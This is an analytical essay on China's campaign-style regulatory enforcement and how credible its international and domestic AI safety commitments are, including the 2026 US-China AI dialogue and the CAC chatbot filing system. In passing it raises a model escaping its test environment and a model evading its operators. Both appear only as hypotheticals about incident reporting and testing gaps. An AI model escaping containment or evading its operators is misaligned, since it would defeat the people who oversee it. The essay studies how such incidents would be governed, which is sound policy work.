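# Campaign-style enforcement cycles in China and the credibility of national AI safety commitments

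## What has been promised on AI safety, and who would enforce it in China

Chinese regulators enforce many of their rules in bursts. An agency in Beijing announces a drive against some kind of offense, and local offices inspect and punish intensively for a few weeks or months, then turn to other matters. Political scientists call this campaign-style enforcement, as distinct from routine enforcement, which the responsible agency carries on at a roughly steady level. Chinese policy toward whole sectors has also swung over several years at a time. Since 2020, the country's technology companies have gone through one such cycle, from crackdown to relaxation.

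Over much of the same period, China has made a number of safety commitments on artificial intelligence. A safety commitment is a public undertaking by a state or a company to limit a risk from AI, whether or not it has legal force. Diplomats and company executives make these commitments, but domestic regulators have to ensure that developers test their models properly, and keep doing so long after the summit. If regulators enforce the rules in bursts, a foreign government may reasonably wonder what happens in between. A commitment's credibility is how probable it is, on the evidence available to others, that China will keep it when doing so becomes burdensome.

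Promises depend on regulators to different degrees. Some need inspectors all year round, while others need only someone to answer a telephone, so it helps to know exactly what China and its companies have promised, and to whom.

### Commitments from 2023 to 2025

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and resolved to study the risks together and to build policies on them in their own countries. The declaration is not a treaty, sets no deadlines, and lets each government decide what counts as a suitable policy. To comply, China only has to keep taking part in the international discussion and have some domestic policy on the risks of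 advanced AI, so the commitment would be very hard to break.

The first talks between the American and Chinese governments devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they ended without a joint statement, a cooperation project or any new rules. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, by China among others, and the Chinese objected to export controls on AI chips. Both sides said they were interested in talking again, but the talks produced nothing a regulator could enforce.

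Opinions differ on the value of the Geneva talks. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* said they had failed to produce meaningful progress and noted that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in the newsletter AI Safety in China by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, credits the talks with the statement on nuclear weapons that came six months later. The main evidence for that link is that the statement followed the talks.

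On 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The only Chinese signatory was the Beijing developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the Chinese state is not a party to them. A company can publish a framework once, but keeping to the thresholds requires it to test model after model, including unreleased ones, and to be willing to stop development or deployment. No regulator, in China or elsewhere, was given the job of checking compliance.

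Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the next commitment on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House statement quoted by Geopolitechs, both governments affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders had never affirmed this together before. The statement has no legal force and no means of verification. Keeping the commitment requires lasting restraint within the armed forces, which China's civilian regulators have no authority over and foreigners cannot inspect. The commitment also leaves plenty of room for uses of AI short of the decision itself. AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and wants the two governments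 to agree on more detailed operational red lines.

In December 2024, 16 or 17 Chinese companies (published counts differ), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of domestic AI safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), organized the signing. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find failures (red-teaming), protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises concern process, so a company keeps them by running the tests year after year, whatever the results. Like the commitments made in Seoul, they are voluntary, but a promise to a body with ministry connections may carry more weight with a Chinese firm.

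The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in February 2025, around the Paris summit. It links existing universities and research institutes, and serves as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up inside government. It cannot inspect or fine anybody. MIRI, a Californian institute that warns of human extinction from AI, lists both CnAISDA and the Bletchley Declaration in the notes to its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They may well be promising signals of interest, but neither gives a Chinese regulator anything to do.

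### Three summits in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

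Guo gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Trump sounded less sure when asked on Fox News whether the two countries would agree on guardrails. He said the leaders had talked about it, but that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing.

Chinese specialists made more specific proposals. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, had written just before the visit that a sweeping framework was unrealistic. She recommended narrow subjects on which interests overlap, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way of communicating about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a similar list, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance schemes that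 the United States alone had defined. Cai does not speak for the government, but if Beijing takes the same position, only Chinese agencies will inspect Chinese developers and check compliance with whatever China promises.

The first exchange came about four months after the Beijing visit, during the trade negotiations. He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads for China on trade with the United States, discussed AI with Bessent during the eighth round of economic talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Commerce Ministry described this as a first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was the first under the trade mechanism. An earlier dialogue had taken place in Geneva.

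Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately, from 23 to 25 September, and produced the most concrete text so far. The two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026." According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI." This difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to treat one government's account of an agreement as the agreement itself.

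A bigger difficulty is that neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The same report quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the new stability last.

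Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November round should settle in a post that appeared in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. Last, it wanted more countries in the discussion. The reporting rules would require governments to share information, where a telephone line only lets them do so, and they are the closest thing to an enforcement clause in anything either side has published about the dialogue.

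### The November round and the "minimum guardrails"

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the competent Chinese department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. About a week before the leaders met again, Bessent spoke of a dialogue on superintelligence in Shenzhen, where the two countries would share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This suggests the American side meant to hold the round alongside the APEC summit there.

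Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no round of AI talks. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared with a caption that still listed the next dialogue for November. Working-level officials may have met without publicity, but the only AI exchange of 2026 that both governments have publicly acknowledged took place in September, within the trade talks.

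The most quoted result from Shenzhen is open to similar doubt. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. The phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said the two thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that they "didn't get into the definition." The Chinese account does not use the word "guardrails." According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's wish and does not list it as something the two sides agreed, although it does say they agreed on an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

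The two versions share a general interest in limiting risk. Officials cannot check compliance with guardrails that have no definition, or with "human control" until someone specifies who must be able to stop which systems, and how fast. Washington was not pressing for more. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

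### The agencies

The officials who made these promises are not the ones who would carry them out. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side at Geneva, and a vice premier responsible for trade led it in September. The agencies that regulate AI companies had supporting roles. Geopolitechs lists four at Geneva: the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and MIIT.

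The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the most important agency here. It leads enforcement of the rules for AI services open to the public, partly through campaigns that since 2025 have also targeted the misuse of AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, steers investment and industrial policy, so it has as much interest in the AI industry's growth as in its compliance. The science ministry funds research and sets rules for ethical review, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and technical standards. Provincial offices handle most of the direct contact with companies, especially the cyberspace offices of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang, where the leading developers are.

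Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds the police, the state security ministry, the armed forces and the diplomats to the list. It argues that no one in Beijing is obviously responsible for a promise about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It also finds that no single institution in Washington is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and the evaluation process that a June 2026 executive order set up is voluntary.

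### The filing system

China has one standing control it could use to apply a safety promise to developers. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it offers the public a generative AI service that can shape opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot.

The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province, submitting documents about its training data and safeguards along with test results for its model. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The provincial office reviews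 the file and may try out the service, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. After approval, the service appears on a public list.

The lists of filed services are growing steadily. Shanghai added three at the start of June and Beijing added two in mid-July, according to headlines on the page of Yicai's *在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This is routine enforcement, not a campaign, and it lets the CAC keep a model off the market until it has passed a test, a power many foreign regulators lack.

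However, it covers less than the international promises in two respects. Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, from politically forbidden material to discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model can pass without anyone examining whether it could help with a cyberattack or evade its operators. The Measures also apply only to services for the public in China, so a model that a company develops and uses only in its own laboratory needs no filing, although the Seoul commitments cover development as well as release. Abiri's commentary in Caixin proposes that the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The filing system would be a natural place for China to add such requirements, provided the test were widened.

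### From Beijing to the province

Even a well-written rule depends on many people to carry it out. A superior (the principal) can have trouble getting a subordinate (the agent) to follow orders when the subordinate has different interests and better information. Economists and political scientists call this the principal-agent problem. It would mostly disappear if the two had the same interests or if the superior could see everything.

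A provincial cyberspace office takes policy direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing, but the provincial Party leadership decides its staff and budget, and that leadership usually wants successful AI companies for the jobs, tax revenue and prestige. The office also knows far more than Beijing about local companies. If it learns that a developer has substantially altered an approved model and skipped the new tests, reporting this would hurt a company the province is proud of, and might raise the question of why the office approved the model in the first place. Saying nothing carries little risk for the office unless Beijing happens to check, and Beijing learns how the province is doing largely from the province's own reports.

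The central government can send its own inspectors, which is expensive in a country with so many companies, or it can tie officials' careers to results, which encourages them to report good ones. It can also launch a campaign that makes one task local officials' top priority for a few weeks.

The incident channel of September 2026 would depend on the same companies and officials. If an engineer noticed that a model had escaped its test environment, the company would have to decide whether to tell the provincial office, and the office would have to decide whether the matter was serious enough for Beijing. An agency in Beijing would then have to agree with the diplomats, and perhaps the security services, on what to tell Washington. Everyone involved would have some reason to wait until the facts were clearer. American officials would learn only what had been passed on at every step, so the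 reporting deadlines that Yuyuan Tantian asked for matter more than the channel itself.

The table sorts the commitments by what China or its companies would have to do to keep them. None of the commitments has legal force. The incident channel appears twice because opening it and reporting incidents through it are different tasks.

| What keeping it takes | Commitment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
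| Continuous enforcement | Seoul commitments, May 2024 (Zhipu AI) | Testing each new model against thresholds, and stopping if it fails |
| | Domestic company commitments, December 2024 | Safety teams and red-teaming in every signatory, year after year |
| | Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Lasting restraint inside the armed forces, beyond the reach of civilian regulators |
| | Incident channel, if reporting becomes a duty | Companies and provincial offices passing bad news upward in time |
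| A single act | Launch of CnAISDA, February 2025 | Done |
| | Opening the incident channel, September 2026 | Naming contacts and setting up the line |
| Communication only | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Taking part in international discussion, with some policy at home |
| | Geneva talks, May 2024, and the AI dialogue agreed in 2026 | Meeting and exchanging views |
| | Xi's call for coordination, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific until the two sides define "human control" |

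## What campaign-style enforcement is, and why governments use it

Beijing uses campaigns, among other methods, to get reluctant local officials to enforce rules. In *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found that over three decades Chinese enforcement had alternated between long, lax periods and short, coercive ones. In a lax period, inspectors make few visits and impose light penalties, and the firms they regulate have a strong influence on them. During a campaign, inspections multiply, penalties get tougher, the central authorities monitor local enforcers closely, and the firms lose some of their influence. Campaigns usually have prominent targets, and some follow a scandal.

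A campaign is a single short, centrally ordered, high-intensity drive to enforce a rule, separate from ordinary inspection and punishment, whereas the rhythm Van Rooij describes covers many years. Whether enforcement is lax before and after a campaign may differ from one rule to the next, and a government could run a campaign on top of good routine enforcement.

Chinese officials seldom use the word "campaign" (*yundong*) for their campaigns because it recalls the Mao era. They prefer "activity" or "action," as the political scientist Elizabeth Perry notes in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*. She quotes the diary of Li Peng, premier during the inflation of 1988, in which someone at a Party meeting proposes "a campaign without announcing it as a campaign" and Li volunteers to run it. Other common labels include "centralized rectification," "special operation" and "enforcement blitz,"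 according to a 2005 article by the law professor Luo Xusheng that Feng (2019) summarizes in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward*. Anyone searching official documents for campaigns has to look for these phrases.

### The working parts

A campaign typically has seven parts, in roughly this sequence: a central order, a temporary command group, borrowed staff, numerical targets, publicity, a closing report and dispersal. The publicity, however, usually starts with the central order and continues throughout.

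The order for a campaign has to come from officials senior enough to override other business. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Party leadership concluded that corruption had helped cause them and declared the fight against it an important task. The supreme court and the country's top prosecutors then gave corrupt officials two and a half months to confess in return for lighter punishment, according to van Rooij's *China's War on Graft* (2005). Courts, prosecutors, police and supervisory departments coordinated their work and kept in close touch with local Party leaders.

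Researchers seldom get to watch a command group at work, but *Campaign-style enforcement*, a chapter in the book *Reshaping the State*, describes one first-hand. Its researchers lived in "County H," a poor mountain county in the southwest, between 2016 and 2019. The campaign there aimed to end rural poverty by 2020 rather than to punish offenders, but both kinds of campaign are organized in much the same way. In October 2015 the county set up a Poverty Alleviation Battle Command under its Party secretary. The members included the heads of the agriculture and education bureaus, a discipline inspector and the armed police. They met around a sand table, of the kind armies use to plan exercises, on which every village had a blue, red or white label showing how poor it still was.

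The Party secretary's rank mattered more than the sand table. Before 2015 a deputy county chief was responsible for reducing poverty, and could not discipline an official who ignored instructions. Punishment required a written report, a decision by a committee that usually met once a month, and then a referral to the discipline inspectors, which left the official plenty of time to lobby or bribe colleagues. With the Party secretary in charge and an inspector in the group, officials could be punished much more quickly.

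The command's staff came from other parts of government. Twelve young officials from various departments ran its office, and the province sent teams of its own people, who stayed on their old payrolls. By an unwritten rule, anyone who did well in the county for two years could expect a promotion on returning. One team leader, from the provincial transport department, controlled 22 million yuan for building roads, which made the county's department heads cooperative. *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, by the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, describes the same technique during the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In the province where Zhou did fieldwork, the government sent provincial officials to every township in the areas around Beijing to keep order, and counties sent their own officials into every village. This lasted several months, and the officials' usual work presumably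 fell to others or went undone.

Targets let superiors check whether officials have carried out the order. The poverty drive set out in 2015 to lift 70 million people out of poverty in six years, more than 30,000 a day. For energy saving, the central government issues detailed tables that score each official and each level of government out of 100. Tucker Van Aken, who took part in such audits in Chongqing, explains in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2015) that officials have to meet the "priority targets with veto power," which rank above "hard" and "ordinary" targets. The total score affects bonuses, promotions and punishments.

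Publicity also has a practical purpose. In 1989 the courts published model judgments and let the public watch trials. Zhou argues that such publicity is meant largely to show officials that the leaders are serious and that old habits are no longer safe. Campaigns punish harshly for a similar reason, to make examples of those punished.

At the end of a campaign, the agency in charge adds up the results. The 1989 drive dealt with 5,167 cases and punished 7,913 people, though according to the closing report some places made far less effort than others. These figures measure how much work officials did, not how much corruption remained. The borrowed staff then return to their own offices. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* describes anticorruption campaigns as starting unpredictably and gradually fizzling out, so a campaign may well have no clear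 end. The amount of compliance that lasts afterward varies a good deal.

### What a campaign is not

*Campaigns, Bureaucratic Cooperation, and State Performance in China* (Chen 2021) describes campaigns and bureaucratic institutions as the two key ways of governing China. Under routine enforcement, each office has its own duties and follows its own procedures at its own pace. For example, under the filing system for chatbots, a provincial office reviews a model when a company applies, regardless of Beijing's other concerns at the time. A campaign cuts across the boundaries between offices and temporarily overrides their ordinary priorities.

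Campaigns today also differ from the mass movements of the Mao era. By one count, the Chinese public had taken part in more than a hundred of those movements by 1969. Deng Xiaoping declared the campaign era over in 1978, and most scholars believed him, with exceptions for birth control and crises such as the SARS epidemic. Perry argued instead that the Party had kept the method and reworked it into what she calls managed campaigns.

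Perry's main example is the drive to build a "New Socialist Countryside," which the Party announced in October 2005 and which promised villages better roads, schools and clinics. The city of Xuzhou sent out 3,078 work teams. Over ten months, the Party gave every county's Party secretary and magistrate, more than 5,300 people in all, a week of training. The language was often Mao's, but the leaders dropped class struggle and the promise of instant utopia, and borrowed ideas from Confucian tradition and from South Korea. They also relied less on villagers, and Perry found that grassroots officials were now the main targets and participants. The *Yan'an Daily* criticized abuses in the drive by warning that some places were showing signs of "conducting a mass campaign." Managed campaigns, as Perry calls them, often build things, so her category is wider than campaign-style enforcement, which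 aims to make people obey a rule.

Blunt force regulation, a term from the political scientist Denise van der Kamp, is harsher. Her book *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) opens in Linyi, a city in Shandong province. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned Linyi's mayor after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. At midnight it cut off electricity to an entire industrial park, including factories that regulators had verified as compliant. It later told 412 more factories to reduce output. The concentration of fine particles in the air fell by a quarter between January and May. A senior local official estimated that the measures had eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. The threat of a debt crisis eventually forced the city to lift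 the ban.

Van der Kamp (2017) distinguished campaigns from blunt force in her dissertation. In a campaign, officials impose more of the usual penalties, sometimes on thin evidence, but a firm still decides for itself how to comply. Officials using blunt force stop the firm from operating without checking whether it broke the rules. For example, a regulator would be running a campaign if it fined every chatbot company that had skipped its filing, and using blunt force if it took all chatbots offline for a month, whether or not they had been filed.

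Feng quotes Li Ganjie, a former environment minister, who blamed local governments for neglecting pollution in normal times and then panicking when Beijing demanded results. They halted production at firms that had complied with the rules, closed small restaurants and removed stoves from people's homes.

Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, define regularized campaigns as waves of intense enforcement that recur by design, so that those regulated expect another. They study the central environmental inspections, in which Beijing sends teams to the provinces in repeated rounds. A factory owner who expects the inspectors back has a reason to keep complying after they leave, and the study found better compliance both during and between rounds.

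### Hard cases

The Cyberspace Administration of China runs its Qinglang ("clear and bright") internet clean-ups every year. These clean-ups still count as campaigns if each round has its own order and its own end, and if the staff go back to other work afterwards. The series as a whole is a regularized campaign, and it would become routine enforcement only if the effort between rounds came close to the effort during them. Zhou argues that as campaigns become more frequent, the bureaucracy absorbs them into its ordinary procedures, and they lose some of their power to shake officials up.

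Suppose that police in a democracy test drivers for alcohol over the Christmas holidays. The chief orders the operation, newspapers cover it, the police count the arrests, and normal policing resumes in January. By the definition above, this is a campaign. Van Rooij also finds campaign-style enforcement in the West, and in 2005 he compared China's anti-corruption drives with American legal responses to drugs, crime and terrorism. The holiday tests may not fit the longer cycle he describes, though, because the police may test drivers steadily all year. Drivers can also contest a penalty before an independent court, which a factory owner in Linyi could not count on.

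Passing a statute is not itself a campaign, because a statute has no end date, but the two often come together. To show what enforcement campaigns contribute to China's legal system, Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu (2012) studied a drive from 2004 to 2007 against the chronic failure to pay wages. A law can also come before a campaign. China's legislature defined corruption offenses in detail in 1988, and the courts and prosecutors launched their anti-corruption campaign a year later. Any law that a campaign leaves behind is then enforced routinely.

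The wages drive lasted about three years and the poverty drive even longer, so campaigns are not always short. Whether a drive counts as a campaign seems to depend less on its length than on whether it is expected to end and pulls people away from other work. A crackdown on a whole sector, such as the one on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, can include several campaigns without being one itself.

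### Why governments use them

One explanation is that the Chinese state uses campaigns because it governs on an enormous scale with few resources. According to Feng, Wang Huning, later one of the Party's top leaders, made this argument in 1990, when he taught international politics at Fudan University, and thought leaders' personal tastes had little to do with it. Chang Jiwen, of a research center under China's cabinet, made a similar argument about pollution in 2017. If they are right, campaigns should be most common where agencies are shortest of money and staff, and should become rarer as the state gets richer.

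The campaigns continued as China got richer. Van der Kamp points out that the state's revenue exceeds 20 percent of GDP, a share comparable to that of rich countries. The number of environmental staff grew steadily from 2005 to 2016, and monitors at all the major industrial sources now measure emissions in real time. Yet between 2010 and 2015, authorities forced factories in 11 polluting industries to halt or cut production in 269 of the country's 287 prefecture-level cities. Wang's defenders could reply that the tasks grew as fast as the budgets, but that would make the theory hard to disprove.

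Limited resources may still help explain where closures happen. Van der Kamp found that higher authorities ordered more blunt-force closures in places with less money for enforcement. In an interview with Goron, also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*, she recalled a local official saying that it was easier to shut firms than to monitor them.

Zhou emphasizes distrust between rulers and their officials. The example is from 1768, when rumors spread across China that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials looked into the cases and rightly decided that they were isolated and had no political meaning. But reporting a false alarm would make the officials look incompetent, and staying silent might look like a cover-up. The emperor suspected a cover-up, and a rebellion behind it, so he ordered the whole bureaucracy to hunt for the ringleaders. Even officials who had decided the cases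 were isolated joined in. By November it was clear that there was no conspiracy, and the emperor called off the hunt and punished a few senior officials as scapegoats.

On this view, a campaign is a ruler's way of breaking up routines that officials use to protect themselves. Zhou expects campaigns in three situations: when a crisis or disaster overwhelms ordinary procedures, when a crisis exposes their failures, and when the leaders change course and the bureaucracy is slow to follow. The number of violations matters much less than what alarms the leadership. In the sorcery case, for example, there were no sorcerers. The 1989 anti-corruption drive and Linyi both fit the theory well. The Olympic mobilization fits only loosely, because everyone had known the date for years. Since almost anything can count as a change of course, the theory is better at explaining past campaigns than at predicting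 the next one.

Zhou also explains why campaigns stop. Officials overdo them, and some use them to settle scores or pursue their own interests. The emperor of 1768 complained that whenever he was strict in one or two cases, all his officials rushed to be strict. As these problems grow, the leaders go back to ordinary administration.

A third account starts from what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organization formally adopts a rule but carries on as before. *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) presents campaigns as a way to close this gap between rule and practice. A campaign brings extra resources and redistributes power so that it is clear who can give orders to whom. County H had both, with its road money and its Party secretary. The study tested the idea on the energy-saving and emissions-reduction policy of the 11th Five-Year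 Plan (2006–2010). It found that a campaign can improve compliance if it provides incentives and sets up a clear hierarchy, which eases the conflict between what is efficient locally and what Beijing regards as legitimate. Campaigns should therefore occur when local governments accept a national goal on paper but ignore it in practice, and the center is willing to commit money and authority to it. Without that commitment, campaigns should be few or weak.

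Van Aken objected that the evidence came from the people responsible for carrying out the policy. In the five years from 2007, Chongqing did not give any of its districts a failing grade for saving energy, although the city's own figures justified at least 17. Officials attributed this to bad data and reasonable allowances for hardship. Van Aken still considered the policy remarkably successful across the provinces. His objection weakens the claim that campaigns change how officials behave, but it does not affect the prediction about when campaigns occur.

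Van der Kamp agrees with Zhou that the officials are the real problem, and adds a reason why the measures are so crude. Beijing can easily tell whether hundreds of factories are shut, but not whether local inspectors are treating them correctly. It also needs to check only once whether the air is cleaner. An official who has quietly left one factory running will stand out. The summary of her chapter *Why Blunt Force Regulation?* (2023) calls such measures shortcuts that make the threat to punish disobedient officials more credible.

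This implies that we should expect blunt force where ordinary targets have long failed, leaders care about the issue, and the results are visible from a distance. Enforcement of AI rules may also favor visible results, since Beijing can count deleted accounts and closed websites but can less easily tell whether a developer has tested an unreleased model honestly.

Some of van der Kamp's own interviews complicate this account. The official who preferred shutting firms to monitoring them also said that indiscriminate closures help bureaucrats hide past misdeeds. When inspectors catch a single polluter, somebody will ask which official protected it, a question nobody raises if every firm is presumed guilty. Van der Kamp replied to Goron that her data cover orders from ministries and provinces, not closures that cities started themselves, and that the lost jobs and revenue hurt local officials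 too. That is a fair reply as far as her data go, but it also means that an outsider who sees a wave of closures needs to find the order behind it before deciding who is disciplining whom.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Campaign-style law enforcement in China*, used official documents and interviews about local policing to study the drive against organized crime, "Sweep Away Black Societies and Eliminate Evil Forces." They attribute it partly to political leaders, who stir up a moral panic about crime and have long believed in heavy penalties, and partly to local conditions, because routine policing had failed and local officials were colluding with gangsters.

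The two halves imply different timing. If leaders drive the campaigns, they should come when looking tough is politically useful, whatever the level of crime. *Politics of Crime Control* (Wang 2020) leans this way, since it examines how the "sweep away black" campaign against organized crime helps to sustain authoritarian rule. If failed policing drives the campaigns, they should come when collusion has become too deep for the local police to deal with. Testing this would require good data on collusion, which the people involved have strong reasons to hide.

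Most of the campaigns described here began soon after top leaders made a decision or became alarmed. That favors Zhou and van der Kamp on timing, while scarcity is a background condition that is nearly always present. But researchers tend to study the campaigns that happened, and alarms that led to no campaign leave much less evidence. Without those cases, it is hard to say how reliably these triggers lead to campaigns.

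### A strong state or a weak one?

Observers have drawn opposite conclusions about the Chinese state from its campaigns. In 2006 the political scientist Minxin Pei argued that the Party had lost its capacity for mass mobilization, which he took as a sign of decline. Perry thinks the Party kept much of that capacity, and that this may help explain its resilience. Many scholars blame the fall of the Soviet Union on an entrenched bureaucracy that blocked reform, and campaigns are a tool against such a bureaucracy. Some admirers of China's pollution policy also see campaigns as a sign of strength, because Chinese cities phased out declining industries in months, while Japan took a decade, with long negotiations and expensive compensation for workers.

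Van der Kamp, by contrast, argues that leaders resort to such measures because they cannot get officials to put steady pressure on polluters. Qi Fanhua of Renmin University, whom Feng also cites, says that campaigns undermine the authority of rules because the same offense is punished more harshly during a campaign than outside one. Wang and Wang list similar costs in criminal justice, including serious procedural injustice.

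Linyi had to back down within months, and van der Kamp found in 2017 that closures across the country fell disproportionately on small firms and informal workers, while the biggest polluters were largely unscathed. If campaigns were simply a sign of strength, we would expect them to last as long as leaders wished and to hit powerful offenders.

State weakness alone does not seem to explain campaigns. If it did, weaker states would use them at least as much, and they would fade as ordinary regulation improved. Van der Kamp found blunt force regulation in the Philippines, India and Britain, but she thinks a lack of resources limits its scale. She told Goron that the Chinese authorities were still using it about as intensively as regulation by ordinary standards.

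Neither view is enough on its own, because each concerns a different ability. Van der Kamp separates coercive power, which lets leaders force people to do something now, from what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, the ability to enforce rules consistently across a territory. On pollution, China has a great deal of coercive power and much less infrastructural power. The government could shut Linyi's factories because it had coercive power, and it needed to because it had too little infrastructural power to enforce its pollution rules consistently.

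It is less clear whether China is unable or unwilling to build steady enforcement. Independent courts, a free press and public protest would expose negligent officials all year round, and van der Kamp thinks the leadership fears them. If so, weak enforcement is partly a choice. Goron suggested that the Party might have substitutes, such as its discipline and promotion systems, and van der Kamp accepted that there was progress. In wealthier areas, leading officials now seem to be promoted more for environmental results than for growth. Local governments are also learning to target enforcement more precisely. By the end of 2019, Hebei province had exempted 1,640 companies and projects with good environmental records from emergency shutdowns, with a review every six months.

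Van der Kamp doubts that such gains will last if they depend only on local officials and national leaders happening to want the same thing. For decades both wanted growth, and Beijing hardly had to pressure local governments. It lost much of its control over them when it began asking them to act against the industries that had made them rich. A campaign is therefore better evidence about one rule, and about who loses by enforcing it, than about the strength of the state as a whole. By the same reasoning, Beijing should need campaigns most for rules that harm something a province values, and many provinces now value their AI companies.

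## What remains after a campaign ends

A campaign can push a province into acting against a firm it has been protecting, but the inspectors go home after a few weeks. How much the campaign achieves depends largely on what the firm does after they leave. Initial deterrence is the improvement in compliance during a crackdown, and residual deterrence is the compliance that persists after it ends. Researchers have measured both, first in police work and more recently at Chinese factories and power plants.

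### Police crackdowns

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman used the two terms in a 1990 review of 18 case studies. Police crackdowns had become common in the 1980s, against drunk driving, street drug markets, prostitution and even illegal parking. Offenses fell at first in 15 of the 18 cases. In most of the longer crackdowns the effect began to fade, sometimes while the extra officers were still on the street. Researchers kept counting offenses after the crackdown in five of the cases, and some of the effect remained in all five. In two it lasted longer than the crackdown itself. Sherman called this remaining effect a "free bonus" and suggested that police might do better with short crackdowns, rotated among targets, than with long ones in one place.

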